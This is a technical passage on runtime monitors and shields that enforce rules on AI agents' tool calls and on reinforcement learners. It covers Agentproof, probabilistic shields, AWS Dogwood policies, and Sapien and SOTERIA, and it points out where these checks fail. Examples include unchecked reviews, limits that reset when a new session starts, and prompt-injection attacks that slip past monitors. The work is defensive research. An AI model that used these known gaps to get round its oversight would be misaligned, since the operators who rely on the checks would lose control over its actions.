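The monitor can run the ten automata separately instead of building this combined automaton, storing ten current states and making ten small updates per event. As Schneider notes, several monitors in tandem enforce all their policies at once, because an event goes ahead only if none of them rejects it. One monitor's refusals also can't violate another monitor's safety property, since an action that doesn't happen can't break it.

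But rules can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted call. Suppose one rule says that the next call after a refund must be a notification, and another says that notifications need a manager's prior approval. If the agent issues a refund before getting that approval, every next call breaks one of the rules. To find such a conflict in advance, an engineer has to examine the combined states, which is one reason to build the larger automaton, or at least the part the agent can reach.

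A single formula can also produce a large automaton. To enforce the rule "exactly ten steps after each refund, the agent must write a log entry", the monitor must track which of the last ten steps were refunds, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Ten one-bit variables can represent all 1,024 states more compactly. Schneider makes a similar argument about access control. His automaton stores a set of entries, each recording that a user has a certain right to an object, and he notes that changes of rights would be awkward to describe with a flat list of states.

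**Parameters** let a monitor apply one rule separately to each of many objects. For example, a rule that no order may get more than one refund needs only two states for a single order, "not refunded" and "refunded", with no refund transition out of "refunded". A single automaton covering 1,000 orders would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A parametric monitor instead uses one rule written for an unspecified order and creates a two-state copy when an order number first appears in an event. It keeps the copies in a table indexed by order number and updates only the one that matches the event. If a session involves three orders, the monitor stores three order numbers and one bit for each.

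Some events, such as a manager freezing all refunds, have no order number. The freeze has to reach every copy, including copies that don't exist yet, so the monitor needs a shared entry from which new copies start. Rule C's limit applies to the whole session, so its parameter has to be the session rather than the order, and each session gets its own counter.

### Agentproof

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents whose developers lay out the work as a graph of steps, such as model calls, tool calls and human approvals. It reads the graph from four common frameworks. Developers can write rules in seven forms, which Agentproof compiles to automata of the following sizes.

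| Form | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
| G !a | a never occurs | 2 |
| a -> F b | after a, b must occur before a occurs again | 3 |
| a U b | a holds at every event until b occurs | 3 |
| a -> F[<=k] b | after a, b must occur within k steps | k + 2 |
| a -> F b -> F c | after a, first b and then c must occur before a occurs again | n + 1 for a chain of n events |
| (A) AND (B) | both rules hold | product of the two sizes |
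| (A) OR (B) | at least one rule holds | product of the two sizes |

At runtime, each automaton is a table. For every event, the monitor checks which of the rule's conditions are true, then uses the results and the current state to look up the next state. The rule "a U b" has two conditions, which gives four combinations of true and false, so its three states need twelve entries. The states, "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated", correspond to the three verdicts, an idea that Xavier and colleagues trace to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. If a rule is violated, the system can warn, block, halt or escalate, depending on its settings. No transition leaves the "violated" state, so a monitor that blocks a call and lets the agent continue has to return the automaton to its state before the call.

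In standard logic, the arrow rule "a -> F b" requires b to follow a, but Agentproof's automaton reports a violation only if a occurs a second time before b. Under the sample email policy, "draft_email -> F human_review", an agent can therefore draft one email, skip the review and stop without triggering a violation. The paper's proof that a trace without a reported violation satisfies the formula does not cover traces that end while the automaton is still waiting for b. The sample policy for software deployments, "deploy -> F approve", also puts the approval after the deployment, so it lets the first deployment through without any approval.

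A company that requires approval before an action needs a rule like A, but the language has no operator for the past. Developers can work around this by tagging events. If the program that records events tags everything except refunds as "not_refund", and every successful identity check as "verified", then "not_refund U verified" compiles to the right automaton. The language can't express rule C by itself, because its conditions test only the tool's name, the type of action, a decision and the tags. They can't add up amounts, so another component would have to keep the total and tag the refunds that exceed it.

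The lookups take negligible time compared with the time a language model needs to propose a call. Compiling five rules took 0.065 milliseconds, and processing 1,000 events took 4 milliseconds, or about 4 microseconds per event.

Agentproof can also check a rule before the agent runs. It pairs each step of the workflow graph with each state of the automaton and searches for a path from the start to a violation. In a test with 15 policies and 18 workflows, this search found all the forbidden-tool and follow-up violations that monitoring had found in 180 randomly generated traces. It also found a missing human review on a path that none of the random traces took. The largest search covered 24 step-state pairs. Separate checks of the graphs found that 5 workflows had structural defects, such as dead ends, and 10 had no human approval step.

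Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weak evidence about agents in use. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects. They also wrote the policies, so it is not surprising that all 15 fit the seven forms. The advance check follows every path in the graph, including paths the agent would never take, and nobody has measured how many false alarms this causes. If an agent can call any tool at any time, I expect the graph to permit almost every order of calls, so the check would flag nearly every rule about order.

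## Why must a shield look more than one step ahead?

In the refund example, blocking the action that would break a rule is enough, because the agent can always wait and waiting breaks none of the three rules. Other systems keep changing while the agent does nothing, so a monitor that checks only the next step can let the agent into a situation where every option breaks a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hot-water tank.

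### The water tank

The tank holds 100 litres, and once a second a controller decides whether the inflow valve is open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out whatever the controller does. In one second, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. The controller must follow two rules:

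- The tank must never overflow or run dry, so the level has to stay above 0 and below 100 litres.
- After opening or closing the valve, the controller must keep the new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear.

The permissible levels, in whole litres, are 1 to 99. Suppose the level is 95 and the valve has been closed for some time. A monitor that checks only the next second lets the controller open the valve, because the level can't exceed 97 a second later. The table shows what happens from there in the worst case.

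| Time | Highest possible level | If the valve is open for the next second | If the valve is closed for the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 95 | at most 97, permissible | permissible |
| 1 s | 97 | at most 99, permissible | breaks the three-second rule |
| 2 s | 99 | up to 101, may overflow | breaks the three-second rule |

After two seconds, the controller has no legal move left. The controller's mistake was opening the valve at 0 seconds, when the monitor found nothing wrong. An overflow isn't certain, since the level stays at 95 if 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out every second. But neither the controller nor the monitor can choose the flow rates, so a monitor that has to rule out an overflow must assume the worst-case rates.

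Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds in which up to 6 litres can enter. From a level of *x* litres, this is safe only if *x* + 6 ≤ 99, so the controller may not open the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits it to three seconds in which up to 3 litres can leave. This is safe only if *x* − 3 ≥ 1, so it may not close the valve below 4 litres. If the level falls to 1 litre with the valve closed, the controller must open it, because another second could empty the tank. It must then keep the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed for the tank has the same two limits, 93 and 4 litres.

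### Turning the rules into a game

With two rules and one valve, an engineer can find these limits by hand. For larger problems, a program can compute the shield in five steps.

1. Write the policy as an automaton. For the tank, it tracks the valve's setting and how long the controller has kept it, and it rejects levels outside the permissible range.
2. Write the abstraction as a second automaton, which accepts every sequence of actions and observations that the real tank could produce. It needs only the range of possible flows, not how likely each flow is. It can also leave out the heater's energy use, which no rule mentions.
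3. Combine the two automata into a game by pairing their states. In each turn, the environment chooses the next observation, such as the water level, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches a state that violates the policy. Because the agent loses only by violating a safety property, this is called a safety game.
4. Find the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
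5. In each state of the winning region, permit exactly those actions after which the game is certain to stay inside it.

The game for the tank has 602 states. Most are in the winning region.

The standard way to find the winning region is to work backwards from the violations. The program starts with all states in which no violation has happened. It removes each state where every available action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. Each round before the last removes at least one state, so the search must end.

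At the top of the tank, this takes two rounds. The first removes the states with 98 or 99 litres in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second, because the level could then reach 100. The second removes the states with 96 or 97 litres in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds, because one second later the tank could be in a state that the first round removed. Opening the valve at 94 or 95 litres can lead to a removed state, so the shield blocks it. The closed-valve states at those levels remain in the winning region, because the controller can leave the valve closed.

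The same search would find the conflict described earlier between the shop's two notification rules. If the agent issues a refund before a manager has approved the notification, the rules leave it with no permitted call. The search removes the state after such a refund, so the shield blocks the refund until the manager approves the notification.

Control engineers worked on this kind of problem long before researchers studied it in learning agents. In the supervisory control theory that Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s, an automaton describes every sequence of events that a machine can produce. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a motor, but not others, such as a breakdown. Ramadge and Wonham showed how to compute the least restrictive supervisor that prevents every violation. Basin and colleagues draw much the same distinction between events a monitor can prevent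 and events it can only observe. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed the shield, a component computed automatically from the rules and attached to a system to enforce them while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The shield prevents violations only if the abstraction allows for everything the real environment can do. The shield permits opening the valve at 93 litres, but if the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the tank may hold 102 litres three seconds later. A cautious engineer might set the abstraction's maximum inflow to 10 litres per second. The shield would be safe, but it would block opening the valve at any level above 69 litres.

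Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield has minimum interference, which means that it blocks an action only if the action could endanger safety. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment it has to cover.

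This result depends on the abstraction. If a particular tank never fills faster than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres is harmless, because the level can reach only 98 litres in three seconds. The shield still blocks the action because the abstraction allows inflow of up to 2 litres per second. The block is a false positive for this tank, and only a more precise abstraction would remove it.

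If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the agent wins the game. Alshiekh and colleagues use this rule because the agent has to behave correctly only in environments that fit the abstraction. Without it, the environment could win by making an impossible move, such as adding 50 litres in one second, and the winning region might be empty. They merge these cases into a single "paradise state", from which the agent can't lose.

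Under this convention, the shield permits every action in the paradise state, because every action there leads back to it. If a broken pipe adds 5 litres in one second and the shield registers the jump, the shield stops blocking actions just when the tank is most likely to overflow. Reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so an engineer could make that event trigger an alarm and a simple backup, such as closing the valve.

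### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. If both use the same winning region, they prevent the same violations, but they affect learning differently.

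With a preemptive shield, the agent learns as if the unsafe actions didn't exist. For a neural network, the usual technique is action masking. The network assigns each action a probability, and the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the others. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield forbids the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.

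Huang and Ontañón (2020) studied this technique for actions that are invalid in a game, in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They showed that masking still yields a valid policy gradient, the quantity these algorithms use to adjust the network towards higher reward. Masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew. The common alternative, a penalty for each invalid action, did not scale as well, and agents trained that way sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. Agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully after it was removed, but this doesn't show that they would behave safely, so it is no reason to remove a shield after training.

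With a post-posed shield, the agent may choose one action and see the result of another. Suppose the controller chooses to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The learning algorithm then needs a reward for "open", although nobody opened the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- **Punish the unsafe choice.** The agent learns that the action is bad without ever causing a violation, but it may still choose the action sometimes after training.
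- **Give the unsafe choice the reward of its replacement.** The agent never learns to avoid the action, because choosing it has no bad consequences.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield then overrides the agent less often, and the agent can learn about several actions in one step.

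Post-posed shields work with any agent, including one that has finished learning and doesn't know about the shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) provide both post-posed and preemptive shields in TempestPy, a library that connects shields to standard learning programs. They note that post-posed shields don't need a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, as preemptive shields do, but may bias what the agent learns.

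Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another ordinary environment. For this to hold, the learner generally has to see the shield's state as well as the environment's, since the shield's state affects which actions the learner can take. If a post-posed shield has to choose a replacement action itself, it must also do so by a rule that doesn't change over time.

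*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that shields that reject actions lack convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning, where the learner is a large neural network. Its method instead adjusts the agent's action probabilities according to how likely each action is to be safe. The adjustment is differentiable, so the network can learn through it. Huang and Ontañón's result weakens this objection to masks, although a valid gradient alone doesn't guarantee convergence.

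A preemptive shield could offer a language-model agent only the tools that are currently allowed. This suits rule A, because the refund tool could appear after the identity check. It suits rule C less well, because that rule restricts the amount and not the tool, so the list would also have to state the largest refund allowed. A post-posed shield could replace a $100 refund with a $50 refund, but the agent might then tell the customer the wrong amount. The monitors described earlier avoid this by refusing the call and explaining why.

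In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues ran small experiments with robots on grids, a simulated car driving around a block, the game *Seaquest*, and the water tank. All the shield computation times they report are 2 seconds or less. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. In the tank, both shielded and unshielded learners found an optimal strategy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends less time on disastrous actions. However, these conditions were favourable, since the grid shields used an exact model of the environment.

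### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield based on a safety game treats every possible event alike, however unlikely. If every action carries some risk of a violation, even one in a billion, the environment can always win and the winning region is empty.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate how likely a violation is. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. For each action *a*, they compute *v*(*a*), the probability of a violation if the agent takes *a* and then makes the safest possible choices. If *v*\* is the lowest of these values among the available actions, the shield permits *a* when

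δ · *v*(*a*) ≤ *v*\*

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits everything. At δ = 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options.

Because the threshold is relative, it can produce odd results. If the safest action has a 40% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 also permits an action with an 80% risk. But if some action has no risk, the shield blocks an alternative with a one-in-a-million risk for any δ above zero. TempestPy uses a fixed limit on risk instead. If no action meets the limit, it permits only the least risky actions.

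Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from smaller mazes and computed the risk of being caught within the next ten steps. They limited the horizon because errors in the learned model add up over time and because the probability of being caught eventually is often 1. The table shows how often the player won during 300 rounds of training.

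| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

How far ahead a shield must look depends on how early an action can make a later violation unavoidable. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough, because the ghosts could surround the player before the shield detected the danger. In the largest maze, the shield still raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the player never won. The tank's shield needs to look only three seconds ahead, because the controller can change the valve again after that.

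### Small risks add up

A probabilistic shield evaluates each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may not. Suppose the limit on the probability of a violation is 1%, and at every step the agent can take a gamble that has a 1% chance of causing a violation and otherwise does no harm. The shield permits each gamble. After 100 of them, the probability that at least one has caused a violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

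*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields with a δ threshold don't guarantee any particular level of safety for the whole run. Pranger and Könighofer say that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold, but their risk measure also assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action, so the threshold limits each decision and not the whole run.

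Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can fully solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one, and the agent's probability of dying must be at most 50%. A strategy that takes the deadly door in only one room, whichever it is, obeys this rule, but a strategy that takes it in both rooms does not.

Suppose the agent is in room 1 and reaches for the deadly door. Whether its strategy is acceptable depends on what it would have done in room 2, which the shield can't observe. If the shield blocks the deadly door in either room, it interferes with an acceptable strategy, but if it blocks neither, it allows the unacceptable one. So once the rule permits some risk, a shield can't always be both safe and minimally interfering. Schneider's halting monitor has a similar limitation, since it can't enforce rules that depend on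 what would have happened in another run.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield couldn't observe it, and their pessimistic shield assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible. In one example, the risk limit is 20%, and the agent chooses with equal probability between an action with a total risk of 19% and one with a total risk of 10%. The optimistic shield permits this because the overall risk is 14.5% if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but the pessimistic shield refuses because the risk is about 23% if it acts as dangerously as possible.

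The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. The pessimistic shield guarantees this, but in the experiments it allowed only the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

A third design fixes in advance where to allow risk, for example by permitting the deadly door in room 1 but never in room 2. It starts with a strict shield and goes through records of past runs, permitting a recorded choice only if the limit still holds for every strategy that the shield would then allow. The resulting shield is safe, but the choices it permits depend on the order of the records, because an early choice can use up risk that would have allowed a more useful one later. Making the shield permissive may also take many records.

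A classical shield, which allows no violations, can check an action using only the current state of the game. The optimistic and pessimistic shields need more state because they also have to track the risks the agent has already taken. For the optimistic shield, this record works much like the running total in rule C, with a risk budget in place of the $500.

### Computing the shield during the run

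A shield computed in advance has to cover every state the agent might reach, including many that it never will. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that instead computes risks while the agent is running, in the time between two decisions, and only for states the agent could soon reach. For example, a robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction. In the meantime, the shield works out where the other robots could be by then and how risky each exit would be. If another robot commits to a route before the first robot reaches the junction, the shield can update the risks.

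They tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, with the same relative threshold as Jansen and colleagues. When the shield looked up to 17 steps ahead, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the slowest took about 3 seconds, and at close to 30 steps the average was more than 10 seconds. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon but depends only slightly on the snakes' length, even though longer snakes greatly increase the number of possible positions. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded player never lost through a collision during training, and after training it won about 96% of games, compared with 54% for the unshielded player.

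Online shielding therefore suits large environments in which danger develops quickly and the agent has time between decisions. It is less suitable when an early action can cause a violation much later, because looking further ahead soon takes too long to compute. The tank's shield would need to look only three seconds ahead, and the controller could use it without storing all 602 states of the game.

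### How large an environment can a shield handle?

An environment can have far more states than a shield needs to model. The largest *Pac-Man* maze has roughly 10⁵⁰ states if the model records which dots remain. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so Jansen and colleagues left them out, which reduced the number to about 10¹². That was still too many for a single computation, so they divided the problem into many smaller models of about a million states each, considered the ghosts one at a time, and ignored those too far away to reach the player within ten steps.

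More recent tools still have trouble with large state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer say that TempestPy can handle only small ones because it stores every state individually, and they plan to represent sets of states by formulas instead. They tested TempestPy on grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With shields set to risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. In another, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

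When an agent can't observe the state directly, its shield has to work with sets of possible states. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states, so computing a shield is hard even for small environments. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) makes this easier by dividing the environment into parts and computing a separate shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the shields permit it. Each part includes the states just across its border, so its shield can also block a dangerous crossing into the next part.

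In one of their mazes, with 257 states, computing a single shield took 6,314 seconds, while computing one in parts took 1,504 seconds. With 401 states, the single computation ran out of time, but the divided one finished in 1,605 seconds. The largest environment for which they give the full size has 49,235 states, and in it an agent had to intercept a robot before it escaped. Only the divided computation finished, in about 77 minutes.

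Carr and colleagues say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier model-based methods could, but their table of computation times shows a smaller gain. In the interception task, for example, the largest environment a single shield could handle had 9,690 states, and dividing the shield allowed about five times as many.

Pranger and Könighofer think the main remaining obstacle to using shields is writing the model. An engineer has to describe the environment in a specialized language, decide which details affect safety, and write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. For their grid worlds, a program generates the model from the definition of the game, but a shop has no such definition. Rules A and C together need only 502 states, far fewer than most of the grid worlds have. However, a model for rules that need foresight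 would have to allow for everything that customers, couriers and payment companies might do between two tool calls.

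## Can the record of past tool calls serve as the state?

Rules A (identity) and C (the $500 session total) need only a record of the agent's past actions. The simplest design logs every tool call with its result and checks each new call against the log. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts to store, because the log holds everything that passed between the agent and its tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of this design, and several research groups published other versions in 2026.

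### From Cedar to Dogwood

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, puts a gateway between an agent and its tools and checks each call there. The original language for its rules is Cedar. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a request based on who makes it, the action and the resource, and can add conditions on the arguments. The gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

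AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar always gives identical requests the same decision, whatever the state of the system. A Cedar rule can therefore limit a single refund to $500, but it can't add up refunds across requests because Cedar keeps no record of earlier ones. It can use facts that arrive with the request, such as a membership tier in the customer's login token. A shop could enforce rule A this way if its login system wrote "verified" into the token, but then the login system would be keeping the state.

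Cedar rules are easy to analyse because they have no memory. A program translates them into formulas and can prove, for example, that a rule never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule for bulk discounts excludes limited-edition products. The analysis shows that narrowing this exclusion to orders of more than 200 units permits more discounts, even though the change looks like an extra restriction.

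Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in the summer of 2026, adds memory to Cedar by letting rules include conditions about earlier events. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates the condition against the event history and adds the result to the request as an extra field, and Cedar then decides as before. Two refund calls that look the same to the agent can therefore reach Cedar with different values in that field.

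AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for AgentCore, lists four operators:

- `formerly within` is true if a matching event occurred within a given period before the request. It is the "once" operator with a time limit.
- `since within` is true if a condition has held ever since some earlier event. A shop could use it to require that the agent has verified the customer and has not switched to another customer's account since.
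- `count` gives the number of matching events in the period.
- `sum` adds up a value from those events, such as the amount refunded.

### The refund rules in Dogwood

Suppose the shop's tools are called `VerifyIdentity` and `IssueRefund`. Rule A then closely follows an example in AWS's documentation, which permits a sale of shares only after an approval in the previous hour:

```
permit (
  principal,
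  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"VerifyIdentity"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.verified: true
    }
};
```

The word `response` matches calls that the gateway permitted and that ran to completion. A lookup that finds no such customer also runs to completion, so the rule has to check the output as well. If the gateway denies a call, it logs an error event, which this condition never matches. The shop therefore also needs a rule that permits `VerifyIdentity`, because otherwise the gateway would deny every identity check and then every refund.

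Rule C needs `sum`. In outline, leaving out the exact syntax, it is:

```
forbid IssueRefund
when the sum, within 24h, of input.amount
     over IssueRefund requests is more than 500
```

When a rule's condition refers to the same action as the current request, the request itself counts as one of the events. If the agent has refunded $100 and proposes to refund another $350, the sum is already $450. A rule that adds the $350 again gets $800 and blocks a legitimate refund.

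The other detail is whether to sum over requests or responses. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once, under a $5,000 limit. None has finished when the gateway checks them, so a sum over responses includes none of them and the gateway allows all three. If the gateway sums over requests instead, it blocks the third. Rule C would have the same problem if the agent proposed three $200 refunds at once.

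A sum over requests can be too high if it still counts refunds that the gateway denied or whose payment failed. The shop can check for such mistakes by running the rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them.

### What the log has to guarantee

According to InfoQ, AWS offers its open-source interpreter for testing the language, not for production use. Anyone who builds a production system has to supply a trustworthy log. The log needs reliable timestamps, authenticated events, and consistent names for tools and fields, and it must survive a crash. The operator also has to record decisions, keep each customer company's history separate, and decide how long to retain logs that contain sensitive data.

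An event missing from the log makes a rule too strict if the event would have given permission, and too lenient if it would have used permission up. If a developer renames the identity tool and forgets to update the policy, rule A blocks every refund because no verification matches, and somebody will soon notice. If the developer renames the refund tool's amount field, a rule like C may have no amounts to add up and stop limiting refunds, which may go unnoticed until the money is gone.

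The same asymmetry appears when history is limited to a session, as it is in AgentCore. The calling program chooses the session's ID and sends it with each request. AWS warns that a new session begins a new count, so a customer who has received $500 can close the chat, open another and receive $500 more. Rule C allows this because its limit applies per session, but the shop may not have intended it. If the agent can choose the ID, an attacker who controls the agent can reset the limit at will. Under rule A, a new session only requires the customer to prove her identity again.

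Conditions can cover at most the last 24 hours of tool calls. In a longer session, refunds more than 24 hours old drop out of the total. A shorter period would suit rule A, because an old identity check proves little about who is typing now, but it would weaken rule C.

Changing the rules also clears the history. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends all active sessions under that set of policies, because the recorded events may not fit the new rules. The next request in each session fails, and the replacement session starts empty. An unrelated edit can therefore give every customer a new $500 allowance. A monthly limit per customer needs a total stored somewhere more permanent, such as the shop's payment database.

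The memory has drawbacks besides the storage it needs. InfoQ reports that evaluation can take longer as the log grows, and that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions. AWS gave this limit on the analysis as its reason for creating a separate language. Neither InfoQ's article nor AWS's documentation gives test results for Dogwood.

### Keeping a place in a permitted sequence

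Dogwood's rules search the history for particular events. A monitor can instead start from a description of all permitted sequences and track how far the agent has got. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for general assistants, whose permitted actions depend on the task. Before the agent starts, a separate language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy is to list the invoices and then pay Acme an amount that appears in the list. The monitor blocks any payment that is made before the agent has read the list, goes to another company, or is for an amount not in the list.

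Sapien allows a call only if the calls so far plus the new one begin a sequence that the policy permits. It checks this with an automaton that also stores the results of earlier calls. Sometimes the agent's place in the sequence is ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob, where each task consists of a search followed by an email. The policy doesn't fix the search words, so a first search could belong to either task.

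The monitor keeps both possibilities. After a second search it still has two, each matching the searches to the tasks differently. When the agent forwards a message, the policy requires that message to be an Acme invoice found by the search for that task. Only one possibility meets this condition, so the monitor discards the other. This method adds stored values to the one Schneider described for automata with several possible next states.

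Even if the policy permits an agent's first tool calls, the agent may not be able to finish its task. For example, it may list the invoices and find none from Acme, in which case the policy permits no payment. A shield would account for every list the tool might return, whereas Sapien covers only the sequences in the policy. Sapien's approach is enough for paying invoices because the agent can stop without harm.

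Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, such as paying bills and sorting email, in which attackers may hide instructions in the data that the agent reads. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks using applications such as GitHub and Notion. They compared Sapien with an unrestricted agent and with an agent limited to one list of tools for the whole task. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could fool any language model that checked untrusted text during the run. They checked whether the policy still permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The table gives ranges across four models for AgentDojo and results with Gemini 3.8 Flash for Toolathlon.

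| Measure | No policy | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out, of 949 | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| AgentDojo: average time per task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon: attacks ruled out, of 212 | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The order of calls and their arguments matter more on Toolathlon because the attacks there, which Tiffany and colleagues wrote themselves, abuse tools that the task needs. Of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depend on the meaning of what the agent reads or writes. For example, an attack can put a false statement in a report that the user requested.

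Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the restrictions as without them. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, and on Toolathlon their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agents' rate. Some failures came from policies that were too literal. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the name in the database was "London Luxury". Checking a call against the fixed rules took less than a millisecond, and most of the added time went into writing the policy.

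Agents recover from a block more often when they have another way to complete the task. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to an allowed one, because the monitor had usually blocked the payment or email that the task required.

### Returning the permitted next steps

If an agent has a plan, the monitor can reply to a forbidden call with the calls that are allowed. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) represents a plan as a graph. Each state lists the available tools, and conditions on earlier results determine the branch. Before the run, a program verifies that no path through the graph breaks the rules.

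For example, one plan for cancelling a flight reservation is to look up the booking, check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it, work out how long ago it was made, and then cancel or refuse. If the agent tries to cancel right after the lookup in Soteria's strict mode, the monitor blocks the cancellation because the current state allows only the check for flown flights. The monitor returns an error that names the available tool, and the agent calls that tool and continues. The monitor needs only the position in the plan and the values the plan has stored, not a log of past tool calls.

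Strict mode also blocks harmless calls. If the customer asks about a second reservation along the way, the agent can't look it up, because the plan has no such step. He and colleagues therefore ran their tests in a looser mode, in which the plan is advice. The agent sees the remaining steps but may call any tool, and a monitor checks each call against the rules and the full log. The systems they compared it with were an agent without a monitor, a language-model judge (NeMo Guardrails) and two rule-based monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). The tests covered four models and 207 tasks, from Toolathlon and from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

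| Measure | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no monitor | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without a violation, no monitor | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed without a violation, best alternative | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed without a violation, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Violations, no monitor | 11 | 17 | 34 |
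| Violations, Soteria | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models. This is less impressive than it looks because the score counts violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, and He and colleagues corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The number of completed tasks is more informative. It rose sharply on the customer-service tasks, where Opus without a plan often gathered all the information and then handed the customer to a human. But on Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a monitor.

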